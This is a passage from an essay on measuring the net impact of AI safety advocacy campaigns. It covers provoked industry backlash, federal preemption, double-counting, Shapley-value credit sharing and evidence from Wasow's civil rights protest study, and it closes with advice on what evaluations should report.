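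If preemption does pass in the invented example, a quarter of the loss of 200, or 50, should be attributed to the campaign. Preemption had a 20 percent chance of passing, and the campaign supplied five of those 20 points. If the campaign never prevented a preemption law that would otherwise have passed, there is a one-in-four chance that this law would not have passed without it. If preemption fails, the loss attributed to the campaign is zero, though the campaign still took a risk. Evaluators should use the odds the advocates faced to judge whether they chose well, and the outcome to judge what happened.

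### Counting the same harm twice

The 40 percent chance that the law passes already includes the effect of everything opponents do to stop it. Suppose lobbyists provoked by the campaign cut that chance from 60 percent to 40 percent. The campaign's gain is then 30 points instead of the 50 it would have been without them. Subtracting another 20 points for their work, which would leave a net impact of 10, counts the same loss twice. In the case of SB 1047, the provoked part of the opposition may have added 17 to 49 points to the chance of a veto. That helps explain why the bill's chance of becoming law was no higher, but it isn't a second loss to subtract from the bill's impact.

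Preemption can also cancel the law that the campaign won. In the example, if passage and preemption are independent, the chance that the law passes and survives is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent, with the campaign and 0.1 × 0.85, or 8.5 percent, without it. The gain falls from 30 to 23.5 and the net impact from 20 to 13.5. This adjustment is correct only if the 200 covers just the other laws that preemption would suspend. Otherwise, the evaluator counts the loss of the campaign's own law twice.

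An estimate of safety advocates' net impact should include damage to laws they did not write, such as the state rules on deepfakes and hiring that the 2025 moratorium would have suspended. Much of the harm from a provoked reaction may fall on groups that had no say in the campaign, so counting only harm to AI safety makes the advocates' impact look better than it was.

### Early opposition and lobbies that last

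Suppose Congress would have passed preemption in 2030 whatever advocates did, but a campaign brought it forward to 2028. The campaign caused two years without state laws. If each of those years does 20 units of harm, 40 units count against the campaign, no matter how long preemption then lasts.

The two years may matter more or less than an average two years. If developers release the most dangerous models in those years, the loss could be many times larger. But opponents who act early may act before they are ready. If anger at a safety campaign had hurried Republicans in Congress into their failed moratorium attempt, it might have spared the states a better-prepared one later. An evaluator therefore has to ask what the opponents would have done with the extra time.

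A lobby can outlast the fight that created it, and the harm it does afterward counts separately against the campaign. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the November 2026 election, which it can spend on future bills. In the example, suppose a standing lobby lowers the chance of one good law, worth 40, by five percentage points in each of the next five years. The expected loss is 2 a year, or 10 in all. If half of the lobby would have existed anyway, the campaign is responsible for a loss of 5, and its net impact falls from +20 to +15.

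Campaigns also leave their own side with assets, such as experienced staff, draft laws that other states can copy, and legislators who know the subject. An evaluator who counts the opponents' lasting gains has to count these as well. Such advantages can fade. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy writer Mark Schmitt point out that public interest lawsuits were a disruptive new tactic in the 1970s but lost force as the companies and agencies they targeted built organizations to fight back. They also warn that passing a law does not by itself secure its effects. Airline deregulation survived strong initial opposition because it created interests that defended it, while the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was undone over the following years. A safety law that wins supporters after it takes effect could therefore make up for some early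 backlash, but if companies quietly erode the law, it could turn out to be worth much less than it seemed when it passed.

### Doubtful claims and very large losses

The five points in the example could be an average that allows for doubt about whether the campaign raised the chance of preemption. If there is a 50 percent chance that the provocation claim is true, and the campaign added ten points if it is, the expected increase is five points. New evidence can change this estimate. A leaked plan showing that the industry had already decided to seek preemption might lower the 50 percent to 25, which would cut the expected increase to 2.5 points and the expected loss from 10 to 5.

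The average combines two possible results, however. The campaign's net impact was +10 (30 − 20) if the claim is true and +30 if it is false. Both are positive, so the doubt affects the size of the net impact but not its sign. When one result is positive and the other negative, the average is a poor summary and the evaluator should give both figures.

Very large, unlikely losses are harder to handle. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the fight over a bill turns AI safety into a partisan cause and blocks, for decades, rules that would have prevented a catastrophe. If the loss would be 20,000, the expected loss is 20, which wipes out the campaign's net gain. Nobody has records that could distinguish a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, yet that difference may determine whether the campaign's net impact is positive or negative.

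Rethink Priorities, a research organization that advises charitable donors, ran into this problem with a model it published in 2023 for comparing charitable projects. The model makes many random draws of the uncertain quantities and calculates a result for each draw. In some draws, a project meant to prevent human extinction causes it instead, and by default the model gives AI projects a "nontrivial chance" of raising the risk. When users allow for a long future, the average result can switch between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 draws to the next. The sign becomes stable only after billions of draws, because a few extreme cases account for most of the value.

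The organization also warned about correlated quantities. Its model draws each one independently, but a correlation between the chance of backfire and the size of the stakes could make the expected value hugely negative. Such a correlation is plausible in politics because opponents probably fight hardest against the laws that would change the most. A campaign for a strong law may therefore have both the largest gain and the largest risk of provoking something worse.

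One response is to give losses extra weight. Rethink Priorities' *How Can Risk Aversion Affect Your Cause Prioritization?* models three kinds of risk aversion and shows how the ranking of causes depends on them. In the simple example, counting each unit of loss twice still gives a net impact of +10, and counting it three times gives zero. An estimate that includes unlikely disasters should also include unlikely large gains, since a safety law might have a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. Otherwise the estimate is biased against advocacy.

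### Whether to credit opponents' mistakes

Opponents sometimes react so strongly that they help the cause they are fighting. One consultant thought the 2025 moratorium had made it embarrassing for Democrats to oppose New York's RAISE Act, and the safety network Public First said that anger at the industry's super PACs was bringing in donations. If a campaign provoked the overreaction, should it get credit for these gains?

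The argument for crediting a gain from backlash is consistency, since the formula compares a world with the campaign to one without it and so counts any gain that exists in only one of them. Some campaigners even plan for such gains. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) recounts that civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma for protests partly because they expected the local police chiefs to respond with violence that would shock indifferent white Americans. It would be odd to leave the effect of that violence on public opinion out of an account of what the protests achieved.

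The argument against crediting advocates with gains from their opponents' excesses is mostly about evidence and incentives. Each further step in a causal chain adds doubt. Advocates also have an obvious reason to believe in these gains, which let them see every attack as good news. A movement that routinely took credit for opponents' excesses might begin to provoke them on purpose, which could harm other people.

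An evaluator should include the gains in the estimate but trace harms and benefits through the same number of steps. Someone who traces harm from a campaign to a super PAC to a defeated candidate should also trace benefits from the campaign to the super PAC to the donors it angered. The share rule applies here too. If a failed preemption attempt brings the safety side sympathy worth 30, and the campaign made such an attempt ten percentage points more likely, the credit is 3. Advocates who claim all 30 make the same mistake as critics who blame the campaign for the whole 20 percent. The evaluator should also list these gains on a separate line so that readers who doubt them can leave them out.

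### What advocates caused and what they are to blame for

a16z and Greg Brockman freely chose to finance a super PAC, and people ordinarily hold someone responsible for a free choice even when another person's actions prompted it. Defenders of advocacy can therefore argue that the opponents are responsible for the harm, and that it should not count against the advocates or should count less.

Discounting the loss because the industry chose to cause it would make the estimate less useful for deciding what to do. If a group's bill leads an industry to seek preemption and the industry succeeds, states lose their laws whether or not the industry acted freely. A group that knows its bill will probably provoke this response needs to count the full expected loss of 10 when comparing the bill with a milder one. Civil rights leaders likewise needed to predict what the police would do, even though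 the police alone were to blame for it.

Defenders make a better argument when they warn against giving in to threats. If advocates drop every proposal that would anger a powerful industry, the industry learns that anger works. The formula can include this effect too. Dropping a bill might make opponents more likely to threaten retaliation over the next one, and an estimate should count that against dropping it. Estimates should therefore include longer-term effects, but they should still include the provoked harm.

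Blame also depends on other things, especially what people could foresee. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), by a donor to AI safety groups, gives an example of unusually large alleged harm. The donor believes that warnings about AI from the nonprofit MIRI appear to have helped motivate Sam Altman to start OpenAI, which the donor thinks greatly increased the risk of extinction. The donor uses the case to distinguish unpredictable harm from predictable harm, and still rates MIRI among the best places to give. If the story is right, MIRI's early work could have caused enormous harm while MIRI deserves little blame, so a critic who proves the harm has not shown that MIRI is to blame for it.

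### Dividing credit and harm among many groups

SB 1047 had three sponsors, and dozens of other organizations have campaigned for rules on AI. Each can say that the industry would have mobilized anyway because of the others. If all of them are right, the backlash was overdetermined, and none of it counts against any one group's net impact, although together they may have caused all of it.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint result among the participants so that their shares always add up to the whole. Each participant's share is the average change in the result when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends it over comparing the world with and without one participant. In one of Sempere's examples, ten people each release a copy of a harmful AI model, and the first release does all the damage, a loss of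 10 million units. If any one of them had not released a copy, the other nine would still have caused the full loss, so each person's counterfactual harm is zero. The Shapley value assigns each person 1 million units of the loss.

To apply the method to the invented campaign, suppose that a second movement wants state laws against discrimination by AI, and that the chance of preemption is zero if neither movement campaigns, 8 percent if only the safety movement does, 15 percent if only the other does, and 20 percent if both do. The safety movement adds eight percentage points if it comes first and five if it comes second, for an average of 6.5.

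| | Points by simple comparison | Points by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Safety movement | 5 | 6.5 |
| Anti-discrimination movement | 12 | 13.5 |
| Total | 17 | 20 |

The simple comparison leaves three points that aren't attributed to either movement. Under the Shapley value, the safety movement's loss rises from 10 to 13. A fair evaluator would then have to divide credit for the safety law the same way, perhaps with unions or legislators who also worked for it.

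The Shapley calculation can also count opponents as participants. Preemption has no chance unless someone lobbies for it, so the five extra points in the original example require both the campaign and its opponents. If the other movement is treated as part of the background, the campaign's Shapley share is half of those points, or 2.5, for a loss of 5. This matches the common feeling that people who provoke a fight and people who choose to join it share the responsibility. But a campaign that used that loss of 5 to decide whether to go ahead would underestimate the damage by half.

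*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations that involve cooperation, and warns that groups will make poor decisions if each claims full credit. In Sempere's example, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a smaller one that does 10. If each donor tries to make the largest individual difference, both will choose the joint project because each counts all 15 units as their own, and the world will get 15 units instead of 20. The Shapley value credits each donor with only 7.5 units for the joint project, so both choose the smaller projects.

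The advice changes once one donor has paid for half of the joint project and can't take the money back. The other donor now adds 15 by completing the project and 10 by doing anything else, so the simple comparison is right. Opponents of AI regulation resemble the donor who has paid. They do not coordinate with safety advocates, and advocates can do little except predict how they will respond. The simple comparison is therefore the better guide for a group deciding whether to campaign. The Shapley value is more useful afterward, when funders compare the records of allied groups.

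The result also depends on how the evaluator groups people. In Sempere's hypothetical example, a charity that sends vaccination reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the evaluator counts the government as one participant, but only about 45,000 if the evaluator splits it into ten agencies, all of them necessary. SB 1047's sponsors could count as one participant or three, and its opponents as one industry or hundreds of firms, and no fact determines which grouping is right.

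When many groups are involved, it is simpler to estimate the effect of the whole movement first, then what each group added. A funder that pays for most of the movement should use the total, because it cannot excuse one grant by pointing to another. A small group deciding whether to join an existing coalition should use only the effect it would add.

### Measuring effects that can be negative

Wasow's study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 shows that researchers can estimate both helpful and harmful effects of the same movement. Wasow measured the Democratic share of the presidential vote, because by 1964 the Democrats had become the party of civil rights. A county counted as exposed if a protest with at least ten participants or arrests took place within 100 miles of it in the two years before an election. In the main analysis, Wasow compared changes in counties'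 votes across the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, which removes the influence of county characteristics that stayed the same. Wasow also looked separately at counties that were at least 90 percent white, where the overall vote more closely reflects how white people voted.

For violent protest, Wasow added a test based on rainfall. After the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. on April 4, 1968, there were 137 violent protests, about 95 percent of them within a week. Rain keeps people indoors and doesn't depend on a place's politics, so differences in rainfall that week come close to assigning protests to places at random.

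| Type of protest | Method | Change in Democratic vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, 1960s and early 1970s | Exposed counties against others over three elections | About +1.6 points |
| Violent, 1960s and early 1970s | The same | −2.2 to −5.4 points |
| Violent, April 1968 | Exposed counties against others in 1968 | −1.6 to −1.8 points |
| Violent, April 1968 | Differences in rainfall, in counties at least 90% white | −5.6 to −7.9 points |

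Rainfall in early April before the assassination, or from April 11 to 30, had no significant relationship with the vote, as one would expect if the protests, rather than something about rainy places, caused the change. Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the 137 protests. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost the real election to Richard Nixon, won about 75 percent of the simulations. This is the comparison the formula requires, except that the imagined world also has no assassination, although the calculation changes the vote only by the estimated effect of the protests.

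The evidence for harm is better than the evidence for benefit, though the rainfall method behind it has been criticized. *When do protests affect policy?* (2017) called the method's use in an earlier study of a different movement an attempt "to get something for nothing". Neighbouring counties get the same storms, so 2,758 counties may amount to only five or ten independent observations. *Do Protests Work?*, a review by the same donor who wrote about MIRI, rated Wasow's evidence on violent protest as medium. It rated the evidence on peaceful protest as low because people may hold peaceful protests where opinion is already moving their way, and no rainfall test covers them.

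Applying these numbers to AI would be a mistake. The political scientist Ryan Enos, quoted by Blei, cautioned against drawing lessons even for recent racial protests, because the destruction and racial tension of the 1960s were so much greater. Lobbying for a bill resembles those protests even less. The study is useful here because it estimated the effects of different kinds of protest separately. A single average for "civil rights protest" would have combined a gain with a loss, and evaluating "AI safety advocacy" as one thing could likewise combine opposite effects from a quiet disclosure bill and a public call to halt AI development.

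### Why advocacy resists measurement

Teles and Schmitt doubt that anyone can evaluate individual campaigns with much precision. Their main evidence is a comparison between two large, well-funded American efforts that used similar strategies. Health care reform became law in 2010, while the bill to limit carbon emissions through tradable permits never reached the Senate floor. They suggest that the difference may have been mostly luck. If so, an evaluator who studied only the health care campaign would learn the wrong lessons.

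They also argue that no single organization is ever responsible for a success, that years of apparent failure can precede a sudden change, and that early wins may mobilize the opposition and make later change harder. They list this last point, the backlash problem, among the reasons interim victories are poor measures of progress. For example, a state law that an organization reports as a success may provoke opposition that leads to a later defeat.

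Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge a whole portfolio of grants over the longest practical period, and to assess advocates' ability to adapt more than the results of any one campaign. This approach accounts for luck better than it accounts for harm, because a portfolio can look successful on average while one grant does lasting damage, especially to people outside the portfolio. In an example they give of such spillover, school reform campaigns portrayed teachers' unions as powerful and stubborn, and this grew into a backlash against all public employees' unions.

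Other contributors to the Stanford Social Innovation Review disagreed. One article argued from its authors' experience that advocacy can be evaluated more rigorously than this. The magazine's *Assessing Advocacy* offered a structured framework to support expert judgment when funders choose between campaigns. The net impact formula is best used to support judgment in the same way. It cannot supply its six numbers, but a funder who approves a campaign has already made assumptions about all of them, and writing them down lets other people object to a particular one.

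### Published estimates that allow for backfire

Few published estimates say how likely a project is to do harm. Rethink Priorities' model does, but it covers projects to reduce the risk of extinction in general and contains no term for a provoked lobby. *Do Protests Work?* comes closer to politics. It pools studies that used weather or similar accidents to identify the effects of protests, and reports the probability of a negative effect for each set of results:

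| Studies pooled | Average change | Probability of a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful protests only, effect on vote share | +1.59 points | 0.2% |
| Peaceful protests and the violent protests of 1968 together | +1.06 points | 19.9% |
| Peaceful protests, effect on public support for their goals | +2.68 points | 17.6% |

Adding one study of violent protest raises the estimated chance of harm from almost nothing to about one in five. The small figure in the first row understates the uncertainty, since it comes from only three studies of large national protests and relies on the assumption that the next protest will resemble them. The writer, who discloses having donated to the protest group PauseAI US, left out a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests because rain in several periods before the protests seemed to predict the vote just as well as rain during them. That study also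 found a positive effect, so leaving it out did not favour the writer's side.

Advocates more often treat the risk as zero. In the discussion of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay on AI governance, a supporter of more advocacy wrote that "bipartisan advocacy is harmless". Working with both parties may well make it less likely that one comes to see AI safety as the other's cause, but it does not reassure a company that expects a law to cost it money. In the formula, "harmless" means that Q₁ equals Q₀ for every possible reaction, which is a strong claim about opponents' plans and needs evidence.

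### What an evaluation should report

A useful evaluation gives readers enough to redo the calculation with their own numbers. For the invented campaign, it could fit in four lines:

| Item | Report for the invented campaign |
|---|---|
| Claim | The campaign made federal preemption more likely by giving its supporters another reason to push for it |
| Baseline | A 15 percent chance of preemption without the campaign, judged from the industry's earlier requests |
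| Range | A baseline between 3 and 18 percent, which gives a net impact between −4 and +26 |
| What would change the sign | A baseline below 5 percent, or a cost of preemption above 600 |

Evaluators should specify which kind of provocation they mean, because giving existing opponents a new target causes a different loss from creating new opponents. They should also explain their choice of baseline, and ideally write it down before calculating the result, since a small change to it can produce whichever answer they want. The range in the table varies only the baseline. A fuller report would also vary the chance that the law would have passed without the campaign, which matters just as much. If that chance were 30 percent instead of 10, the gain would be 10, and the campaign's net impact would be zero even with the original baseline for preemption.

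Researchers can use the last line to decide where to look. If they found a trade association's plan from the year before this campaign with a draft preemption bill attached, the baseline would rise toward 20 percent and the net impact toward +30. If they found minutes showing that the association had considered preemption, dropped it, and returned to it only once the campaign began, the baseline would fall toward zero and the campaign would be a net loss.
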